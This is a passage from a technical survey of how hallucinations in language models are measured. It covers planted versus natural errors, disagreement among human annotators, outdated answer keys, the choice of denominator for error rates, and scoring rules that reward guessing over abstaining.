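A detection rate for planted errors is useful only if the checker does about as well on the errors models make themselves. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on both kinds in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. The planted errors came from HaluEval, for which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request. The models' own errors came from RAGTruth, released in 2024, and the team's own dataset, TRIVIA+. In both, human annotators labeled errors that models made while trying to answer correctly from documents.

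Chen and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. A detector trained on examples from each set scored 0.996 on HaluEval but 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without this training, scored 0.825, 0.617 and 0.694. The researchers conclude that errors produced on request are easier to detect.

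F1 also falls when errors are rarer, however, even if the checker is just as good. Half of HaluEval's answers contain errors, compared with about 18% of the RAGTruth answers in this test. The published figures are enough to work out the false-alarm rates, which don't have this problem:

| Checker | Test | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | HaluEval | 99% | 0.1% |
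| Trained detector | RAGTruth | 70% | 9% |
| Trained detector | TRIVIA+ | 77% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HaluEval | 87% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RAGTruth | 86% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | TRIVIA+ | 82% | 29% |

The trained detector was much worse on natural errors, probably because it had learned to recognise the style of GPT-3.5's deliberate mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed about equally well on HaluEval and RAGTruth, and only slightly worse on TRIVIA+. So planted errors seem to be a poor test of a checker trained on similar ones, but a reasonable first test of a general model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so its absolute scores don't show how well current checkers perform.

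TRIVIA+ also has much longer documents, up to 94,000 characters. Claude's F1 fell from 0.71 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and the trained detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that locating evidence is difficult. But Chen and colleagues report only F1 for each length range, so part of the drop could again be because errors are rarer in longer documents.

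Newer models still have trouble with small distortions. Liu and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1,453 citations along with the cited passages, and asked them to label each citation as correct or as one of nine kinds of error. Researchers had planted most of the errors. With reasoning turned on, the models' F1 scores were 0.92 to 0.99 for claims with no support in the passage and 0.73 to 0.87 for wrong numbers. They scored only 0.28 to 0.53 for claims broader than the passage and 0.19 to 0.43 for partly supported claims.

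The low scores do not mean that models missed most of these errors, because a model that noticed an overgeneralization but called it partial support got no credit. Scores for the "correct" label are more useful here because they depend only on whether the model found some fault. They ranged from 0.78 to 0.86. For every 100 sound citations a model passed, it missed an error or raised a false alarm in roughly 33 to 56 other cases.

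Liu and colleagues also combined the nine kinds of error into one label and report much higher scores, averaging 0.92 to 0.97 across the two remaining labels. These figures conflict with the others, because a model that scores 0.86 on correct citations can't average more than 0.93 over two labels, even with a perfect score on the incorrect ones. Until someone resolves the conflict, the lower scores are safer to rely on.

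Even a careful test may not predict how a checker will behave on other material. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested five checkers on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled:

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 92% | 50% |
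| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

They then ran the same five checkers on answers from AI research agents. For the same answers, the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. Three of the checkers could be compared citation by citation, and when one flagged a citation, another agreed less than a third of the time.

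With a 75% false-alarm rate, DeBERTa-NLI would have flagged far more than 18% of the citations in these answers, so that rate clearly did not carry over. A tester therefore needs to plant errors in the kind of answers, with the kind of sources, that the checker will later judge.

### When people disagree

Human labels can be wrong, though planted-error tests treat them as correct. Individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were about 77% accurate after two rounds of training. When two of them agreed, accuracy rose to 89%, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence. Gharsallah and colleagues describe an earlier study, TRUE, which re-examined 80 examples where its three best checkers all disagreed with the human label. The label was wrong in 35 of them.

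Replacing people with a language model doesn't solve this. Chen and colleagues found that one checker had an F1 of 0.93 against labels from a language model, but 0.69 against the human labels. Models can miss the same errors, so a checker can score well by agreeing with the model that wrote the labels even when both are wrong.

Other disagreements are about what counts as an error, and nobody has made a mistake. One citation in Liu and colleagues' set describes a dataset as having 300 more annotations than an earlier one, but the actual difference is 278. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated this correctly and accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation, while the researchers counted it as an error. Many readers would agree with Claude, at least if the sentence had read "about 300".

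Another citation described a dataset as including "user questions". The source mentioned only a training set for a program that classifies users' intentions. The annotators thought this implied questions from users and marked the citation correct, but noted it was borderline. Five of the eight models disagreed. A test that counts those five verdicts as false alarms partly measures whether a model draws the same inferences from a source as the annotators.

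Written rules can settle some of these cases in advance. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of summaries, instructs annotators to require that a summary preserve the strength of the original claim, but to let it omit peripheral details such as the names of institutions. Under those rules, "must never" would fail, but leaving out the name of the agency behind the dorvanil guideline would not. Annotators would still have to decide whether the intensive-care exception is peripheral.

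Severity grades help because a single count gives rounding 278 to 300 the same weight as turning a daily limit into a limit per dose. Suppose two models each have 20 flagged claims out of 100, but 15 of one model's errors could harm a patient and only 2 of the other's could. Their equal hallucination rates would hide that difference. People make minor errors too. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical journals that estimated that 11.9% of citations misrepresented their source in a major way and 11.5% in a minor one.

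But grading errors by severity gives annotators another judgment to disagree about, and severity depends on the reader. "Must never exceed 3 g" is a cautious error for a patient at home, but it could lead a doctor in intensive care to withhold a dose that someone needs. Grades also divide the errors into smaller groups, so a tester needs more questions to compare two models on serious errors alone.

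Testers can save work by having experts grade only the claims the checker flagged. But if the checker accepted the 3 g limit on each dose because it follows from the guideline, the experts would not grade the most dangerous claim about dorvanil.

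## Facts and answer keys that go out of date

Suppose the agency behind the dorvanil guideline revises it in May 2026 and lowers the limit for adults under 50 kg from 3 g to 2 g. A tester who runs the question in December, using an answer key and a snapshot from January, gets these verdicts:

| Answer, citing the guideline | Right in December? | January answer key | Support check, January snapshot | Support check, current guideline |
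|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 g | No | Correct | Supported | Unsupported |
| 2 g | Yes | Wrong | Unsupported | Supported |

A check against the January material grades both answers incorrectly. It counts the current answer as a hallucination, which raises the measured rate. It also passes the outdated answer, which lowers the rate, because the saved guideline contains that figure.

An outdated answer key can mark current answers as hallucinations and accept old ones as correct, and which error is more common depends on the model. Suppose 10 of 100 answers have changed since the tester wrote the key, and two models both know the other 90. If one model gives the ten current answers and the other gives the ten old ones, the first gets a measured hallucination rate of 10% and the second gets 0%. Their true rates are 0% and 10%. A key that was wrong from the start raises the measured rates of most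 models by about the same amount, but an outdated key favours models whose knowledge is as old as the key.

Many legal answers go out of date. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) includes a question about whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still governs challenges to abortion restrictions in 2026. The test was a real legal standard, but the US Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. A model that answers yes is therefore wrong, even though a 2021 snapshot of case law would support its answer.

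### How many answer keys are outdated

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five public question sets that researchers still use widely. In one of them, SelfAware, the answer key gives China as the most populous country, though India has since overtaken it.

A language model first picked out the time-sensitive questions, those whose factual answers can change. A search program then looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. Eight models answered the same questions without web search, and another language model judged whether the answers matched.

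For each of $n$ time-sensitive questions, let $y_i$ be the answer in the key, $y_i^*$ the current answer that the program found, and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer. The dataset drift score is the share of keys that differ from the current answer:

$$\text{DDS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

The evaluation misleading rate is the share of questions where the model gives the current answer and the key marks it wrong:

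$$\text{EMR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

The temporal alignment gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the key:

$$\text{TAG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\right)$$

These are the published results. The last two columns are shares of the time-sensitive questions only.

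| Question set | Released | Questions | Time-sensitive | Outdated keys (DDS) | Current answers marked wrong (EMR), lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 9.16–19.92% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 7.56–17.11% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 9.52–24.06% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 8.13–23.13% |
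| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 10.51–22.46% |

The effect on a whole question set is much smaller. The key is outdated for 0.8% of TriviaQA questions and 7.2% of TruthfulQA questions. Across the five sets, marking current answers wrong lowers a model's overall score by between 0.2 and 4.5 points. Like keys that were wrong from the start, outdated keys matter mainly when comparing good models.

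The misleading rate (EMR) counts only current answers that the key marks wrong. The gap (TAG) also subtracts outdated answers that the key marks right, so EMR minus TAG gives the share of answers that were outdated but earned credit. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an EMR of 7.56% and a TAG of −12.44%. The key therefore marked 7.56% of its answers wrong although they were current, and 20% right although they were outdated.

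GPT-4o-mini had the opposite result, with a gap of +4.44%. It beat Llama 3.1 8B on these questions by 73.3% to 70.0% under the old key and by 77.8% to 57.6% under current answers, so the old key understated its lead by about 17 percentage points.

### Problems with the published figures

BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, and it would be strange if nearly two thirds of its time-sensitive answers had flipped in six years. The study's other figures rule this out. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.78% of these questions. On 17.11% of them, its answer was current but differed from the key, which leaves 60.67% where it matched both. The keys for that 60.67% are therefore current, so at most 39.33% of the keys are outdated.

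The published figure for Natural Questions, by contrast, is too low at 24.19%. GPT-4o-mini gave current answers that were marked wrong on 24.06% of the questions, and outdated answers that were marked right on another 11.02%. The key must be outdated in both cases, so at least 35.08% of the keys are outdated.

The published figures for both sets, 63.78% and 24.19%, are identical to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current answers on the same sets. Someone probably copied the wrong numbers into the table. Jiang and colleagues use these two figures as the ends of their headline range. The other three figures pass the same check to within about a point, and "roughly a third of time-sensitive keys" is a better summary than that range.

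The correction also weakens their suggestion that older question sets are more outdated. BoolQ was the main evidence for it, and TriviaQA and TruthfulQA have nearly equal drift scores although they are five years apart.

Even the corrected figures depend on the automatic lookup. Reviewers judged 89.52% of 105 looked-up answers accurate. When the lookup is wrong and the key is right, the method counts the key as outdated. If every wrong lookup disagreed with the key, SelfAware's outdated share would fall from 28% to about 20%.

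Other errors lower the estimate. The program's instructions allowed evidence that was "not the most recent", so it may have found an old answer and missed a change. In a hand-checked sample, about one in six questions the language model had labelled time-sensitive were not, and including them lowers the share of outdated keys.

The tested models date from 2023 and 2024. All have at most 14 billion parameters except GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. A current model with web search would give up-to-date answers much more often, so it would probably lose more points when graded against an old answer key.

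Question sets about fast-changing facts also go out of date, even when their authors expect the facts to change. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, collected 144 questions from three such sets and reviewed the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with web search. In 76% of the failures caused by mistakes in the test's own answers or sources, the right answer had changed since it was recorded. In another 10%, the source page no longer supported the answer. The two models failed only 94 times between them, so these percentages rest on a small number of cases.

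### How old documents affect models and checkers

Giving a model documents from an old corpus can also change its answers. Jiang and colleagues ran BoolQ's questions with and without the passage that comes with each one. With the passage, seven of the eight models shifted toward the old answers, and Llama 2 barely changed. Qwen2.5-7B's gap went from +2.67% to −12.22%, and Qwen2.5-14B's went from +4.67% to −13.56%.

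Some of this shift is just successful reading, since BoolQ is a comprehension test whose answer keys come from its passages, and a model that reads the passage properly will agree with the key more often. But the result also shows that old documents supplied in a test can lead a model to give an outdated answer, which is then scored as correct.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms, each with a former answer, a current answer and dated official sources. To separate the effect of outdated documents from ordinary ignorance, they counted how often such a document changed an answer that the model had got right without it.

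When the prompt didn't tell the models to trust the document, an outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct medical answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told them to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The higher figures partly measure obedience to the prompt, which is arguably correct behavior. In a separate test of a stronger model, GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers the model had got right without it.

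Dating the documents did not help much. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document fixed and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was sometimes still valid and sometimes not, but the models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched answers correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47. A tester who saves the dorvanil guideline should therefore record both when the agency published it and when it stopped applying.

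Such records are often incomplete, which can mislead a checker. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with RFCs, the numbered documents that define how the internet works. The publisher's index lists which RFCs have replaced older ones. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that cited the old document as current and asked four models to check it.

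All four models caught at least 47 of the 48 errors when they had a correct entry from the index. A simple lookup would have caught them all. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The models could also read the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and the new document. The table shows how many of these 24 errors they caught:

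| Checker | Documents only | Documents and faulty record | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every checker did worse with the faulty record than with no record. Changing the record's wording from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, barely helped. The warning restored most of the lost detections for three models, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer document had amended but not replaced, compared with none when it had the faulty record and no warning.

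Twenty-four cases from one publisher are too few to rank the checkers. They also probably make the documents-only results look better than they should, because most replacements were easy to spot from their nearly identical titles. Still, the drop is large enough to change how a tester should use such a record. A listed replacement is good evidence that a document is out of date, but the lack of one doesn't reliably show that the document is current, as with the possibly repealed article of the Ukrainian Labour Code. It seems safer to look up replacements with a program and have the model check the documents separately, without seeing the record.

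### Asking the same questions every day

A model's answers can also change when the facts have not. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers by hand on five criteria, including timeliness (whether the information was current) and consistency (whether the answer stayed materially the same).

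Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports mixed results. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or figure. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

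Some chatbots also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A tester could easily mistake this for an outdated answer, since both use a real rule outside the place or period it covers.

Repeating a test daily makes it easier to tell why an answer changed, whereas a single-day test records only that day's answer. If several chatbots switch to a new figure in the same week, the fact has probably changed and the answer key needs checking. If one chatbot alternates between two figures, the problem is more likely in the chatbot. Twenty-two questions about British public life can't measure how often chatbots give outdated answers in general, but they can show that one day's answers don't reliably predict the next day's.

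### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest fix is to ask only about facts that don't change, as Wei and colleagues did for SimpleQA. The answer key then stays correct for years, but the test can't detect outdated answers, so a model could get a perfect score and still recommend drug doses that have since been revised.

A middle course is to keep changeable questions and estimate how soon each answer will expire. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels questions by the expected time until the answer changes, and by whether that time depends on circumstances. A country's prime minister, for instance, is more likely to change near an election. Testers could use such labels to decide which answer keys to recheck weekly and which yearly. However, a language model generated the labels, so some answers will change sooner than predicted.

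Another option is to put a date in the question. The answer to "What was the highest daily dose on 1 March 2026?" does not change over time. Shah and colleagues used questions of this form, which also let them check whether a model objected to every old document regardless of the date.

People rarely include the date in their questions, though doing so can improve the answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) describes an experiment that tested models on positions where one person had replaced another. In 4.1% to 10.3% of cases, models favoured the former holder even though they could still produce the newer name. Adding one line with the date fixed 61% to 81% of these errors. A test made up only of dated questions would miss most of these errors.

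Testers can instead store each answer with the period in which it was valid. For dorvanil, the key would have one entry for 3 g that ends in April 2026 and another for 2 g that starts in May and has no end date. The tester then uses whichever entry applied on the day of the test. This takes more work than storing one answer because someone has to notice the revision and close the old entry.

*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates questions automatically from databases that store the period during which each fact holds. A program writes a database query with a time condition, GPT-4o turns it into an ordinary question, and the database supplies the answer. One question asks which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019 (Michel Temer). Updating the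 database also updates the questions and answers.

Evaluators can also use the stored dates to check a model's explanation. Kim and colleagues found that models named the right answer but gave a wrong date in 21.7% of cases on average. For example, a model might correctly name the current king of Sweden but get the start of his reign wrong. A test that checked only the name would count this as fully correct.

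This method has its own errors. GPT-4o translated 91.5% of the queries correctly, so up to one question in twelve is faulty unless someone reviews them. The database also treats a fact with no end date as current, so a fact that someone forgot to update looks the same as one that hasn't changed. Many facts, including the dorvanil limit with its exceptions, don't fit neatly into a table.

Keeping the old answers alongside the new ones lets a tester separate outdated replies from other mistakes. *ViAdminShift*, a test based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, stores the answers from both before and after the reform. It also includes facts that the reform did not change, which show whether the model knew the subject in the first place.

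*LiveSearchBench* (2025) uses a program to compare two dated snapshots of Wikidata, a free database of facts, and write questions only about entries that are new or different in the later one. It keeps only questions with exactly one answer in the later snapshot. This produces fresh questions with little effort, but an entry can be new to Wikidata when the fact is decades old. A model's error rate on these questions also doesn't show how often it is outdated on the questions people usually ask, because the test covers only recently added or changed entries.

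The remaining option is to refresh the whole question set regularly. According to Kim and colleagues, RealTimeQA, which took its questions from weekly news, had to stop because preparing them by hand cost too much. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) also describes manual updates as slow and expensive.

Updating an answer key automatically can make it worse. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are outdated and a search program finds the current answer 90% of the time, about as often as Jiang and colleagues' program did. If the program overwrites the key, it corrects 27 outdated answers but replaces 97 correct ones with errors. A tester would do better to have a person review only the roughly 125 questions where the program and the key disagree.

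The program also can't simply take its answer from the newest page. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the right evidence mixed with misleading pages. Its accuracy fell by 6.3 points when the misleading pages were only outdated, and by 15.3 points when they also included pages, often newer, that answered a slightly different question. A recent article about dorvanil doses for heavier adults could mislead a refresh program in the same way.

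Refreshing a question set also breaks comparisons over time, as happened when the questions in AA-Omniscience changed. Ahmed and colleagues deal with this by freezing each version of their test and publishing later changes as new versions with a changelog. This keeps older results reproducible, but comparing an old model with a new one requires running both on the same version, and developers may have withdrawn the old model by then.

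Testers can partly solve this problem by saving every model's answers. If one model takes the test in January and another in December, the tester can compare them on the questions whose keys did not change in between. For the other questions, the tester should score each answer against the key that was valid on the day the model gave it. Otherwise, the January model would lose a point for giving the 3 g limit, which was correct until the agency lowered it four months later.

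## Turning verdicts into a rate: refusals, totals and margins of error

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 79 right and 12 wrong and abstains on 9. Model B gets 45 right and 2 wrong and abstains on 53. Testers divide the wrong answers by at least three different totals:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12 of 100, or 12% | 2 of 100, or 2% |
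| Attempted questions | 12 of 91, or 13.2% | 2 of 47, or 4.3% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 12 of 21, or 57% | 2 of 55, or 3.6% |

The first rate is the chance that someone who asks one of these questions gets a false answer. The second is more useful to someone who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it. The third estimates how often a model that doesn't have the right answer gives a false one instead of declining to answer. All three are reasonable, but a reader who saw only "57%" could easily think model A is wrong more often than right.

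### How AA-Omniscience scores models

AA-Omniscience uses the third total. Its grader sorts replies into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstentions ($a$), and Jackson and colleagues define

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Model A has a higher net score than model B, 67 to 43, but B has a lower hallucination rate. This can happen because right answers raise the net score directly, while the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly.

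The current leaderboard shows the same split. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads Artificial Analysis' ranking with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference means it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57% (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding). Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Jackson and colleagues found that smaller models generally answer fewer questions correctly. It very likely got its low rate by declining most of the questions.

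The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose an earlier version of model A got 70 questions right and 12 wrong and abstained on 18, for a rate of 12 out of 30, or 40%. If the model then learns the answers to nine of those 18 and still gets 12 wrong, its rate rises to 12 out of 21, or 57%.

This affects the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis' methodology, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 points out of 100, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. Model A would get 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it answered one more question correctly instead of abstaining, it would get 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00. The 0.04-point loss is trivial, but a correct answer shouldn't lower a model's score.

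Some of the grading rules also affect the rate. Partially correct answers count in the total but not as hallucinations. In Jackson and colleagues' example, the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per ton of coke, and "25" counts as partially correct. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by rounding uncertain answers. The original grading instructions also count a reply as an abstention if it contains an admission of not knowing followed by two candidates, one of them wrong. The instructions are not entirely consistent, since "100.2 million" counts as correct when the key is "100 million", but "28.1 million" counts as only partially correct when the key is 28.

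### Silence and short answers

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, whether the rate is taken over all questions or only those not answered correctly. Its rate over attempted questions would be undefined, because it attempted none. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem with their net score. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested at launch in November 2025. All of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions. On the current Intelligence Index, declining every question would earn 5 of AA-Omniscience's 15 points, the same as answering every question and getting half of them right.

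Some tests contain only questions that the model should decline to answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as the share of cases in which a model answered when it should have abstained. One of its tests consists of 100 TruthfulQA questions with the supporting evidence withheld, so a program that printed "ABSTAIN" every time would get a perfect score. The paper's other test, with 50 items, includes questions that the model should answer, so it can also measure unnecessary refusals. An instruction to abstain without evidence reduced the hallucination rate of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to 0%, but both then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

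With long answers, a model can lower its hallucination rate by writing less. Suppose one model answers a question about dorvanil with 5 claims, all true, and another gives the same 5 claims plus 15 more, of which 3 are false. The first model's rate is 0% of claims and the second's is 15%, but the second gives the user 17 true claims instead of 5. Which answer is better depends on what the false claims are. The rate alone isn't enough to decide, so a tester should also report the number of true claims per answer, or the share of a fixed list of expected facts that each answer contains.

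Brevity helps even more when a single error fails the whole answer. In Artificial Analysis's version of a test for legal agents, for example, a piece of work with one material hallucination gets no credit. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error is $1-0.98^n$ for answers of $n$ claims. That is 10% for 5 claims, 33% for 20 and 64% for 50. A model that cut its answers from 20 claims to 5 would lower this rate by more than two thirds without becoming any more accurate.

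### A rate that counts correct citations

Sometimes the problem is the top of the fraction. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, tested 11 models on life cycle assessment, the practice of estimating a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. Seventeen practitioners reviewed the answers. For questions that asked for sources, they marked each citation as correct and relevant, nonexistent, real but irrelevant, or impossible to access. The paper gives the hallucination score for a question as

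$$h_q = \frac{x}{N_c}$$

where $x$ counts only the correct citations in the answer and $N_c$ counts all of them. Read literally, a model with flawless citations has a hallucination rate of 100%.

The mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the results. The abstract warns of hallucinated citations at rates of up to 40%, which makes sense only if a high rate is bad. Reviewers marked none of several models' citations as hallucinations, so the results section puts those models' rates below about 10%. The printed formula would give them high rates.

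Changing the formula to $1 - x/N_c$ doesn't fully fix it, because it would count irrelevant and inaccessible citations as hallucinations along with invented ones, even when a paper is inaccessible only because of a paywall. The text also describes dividing by the number of verifiable citations, which is a different total from $N_c$.

Donaldson and colleagues then average the scores across questions, so every answer has equal weight however many citations it contains. Suppose one answer has a single citation, which is invented, and another has nine real ones. Averaging the two answers' scores gives a hallucination rate of 50%, while pooling the ten citations gives 10%. Either method is acceptable, but a tester has to say which one they used.

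A count of zero also needs careful interpretation. The paper suggests that detecting a hallucination rate of $H$ takes at least $1/H$ citations, or ten for a rate of 10%. But a model that invents 10% of its sources has a 35% chance of inventing none in ten citations. That chance falls below 5% only with about 30 citations.

### Why right/wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models favor guessing over abstaining, like an exam that gives no points for a blank answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

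"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded replies strictly as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer that contains a hallucination could score 5 or 6.

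Kalai and colleagues also explain why models make so many wrong guesses. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. In a simplified setting, they prove that after its first stage of training, a model will hallucinate on at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers can later train the model to abstain on these questions, but it then loses the points it would have earned from lucky guesses.

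Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The last column is the score if each wrong answer costs a point:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

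o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower on accuracy because it abstained, even though it could answer at least as many questions correctly.

The classic remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and an abstention earns 0, answering earns on average

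$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is positive when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, a tester sets $L = t/(1-t)$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the 3 as 2.) A model with 60% confidence that the dorvanil limit is 3 g should answer if the penalty is 1 point, since it would gain 0.2 points on average, but abstain if the penalty is 3 points, since it would lose 0.6 on average.

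AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could cut the penalty to half a point, which would make declining to answer less competitive. It would also make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 33%.

Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The prompt should state the penalty so that a model can adjust to it, and testers should apply such penalties to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, because few people look at separate hallucination tests. To show the effect, they had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. With a stated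 penalty of 1 point, the method raised every model's score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro. Developers would therefore have reason to adopt the method if they scored models with the stated penalty, but not if they cared only about accuracy.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The further claim that leaderboards are a main reason hallucination persists is plausible but much harder to test, because it depends on how developers respond to scores. The best support comes from training, where the incentive acts on the model directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training with right/wrong rewards often makes a model's confidence less reliable and increases its wrong answers in other subjects. The paper adds a penalty to the right/wrong reward, the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. The penalty is 0.81 for a wrong answer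 given with 90% confidence and 0.01 for one given with 10% confidence. Models trained this way kept their accuracy and stated their confidence much more reliably.

A model can report its confidence accurately and still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gave a wrong answer every time and reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

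Stating the penalty helps only if models act on it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). Moon prompted each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a threshold. The prompt gave abstentions partial credit equal to the threshold, which creates the same incentive as a penalty.

At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points. The wording of the prompt affected abstention much more than the threshold did.

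Moon tested whether the models ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right. Each model was given a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037, even though they only had to compare two numbers.

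Larger models seem to do better. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four scored below zero when each error lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Those runs date from February 2026, and newer models may follow the rule properly. Until someone shows that they do, a high abstention rate under a stated penalty is weak evidence that a model is weighing its confidence. A tester can check by running the same questions at several thresholds. A model that declines a question at 50% but answers it at 90% isn't following the rule. For one of the models Moon tested, up to 40% of the questions produced inconsistencies of this kind.

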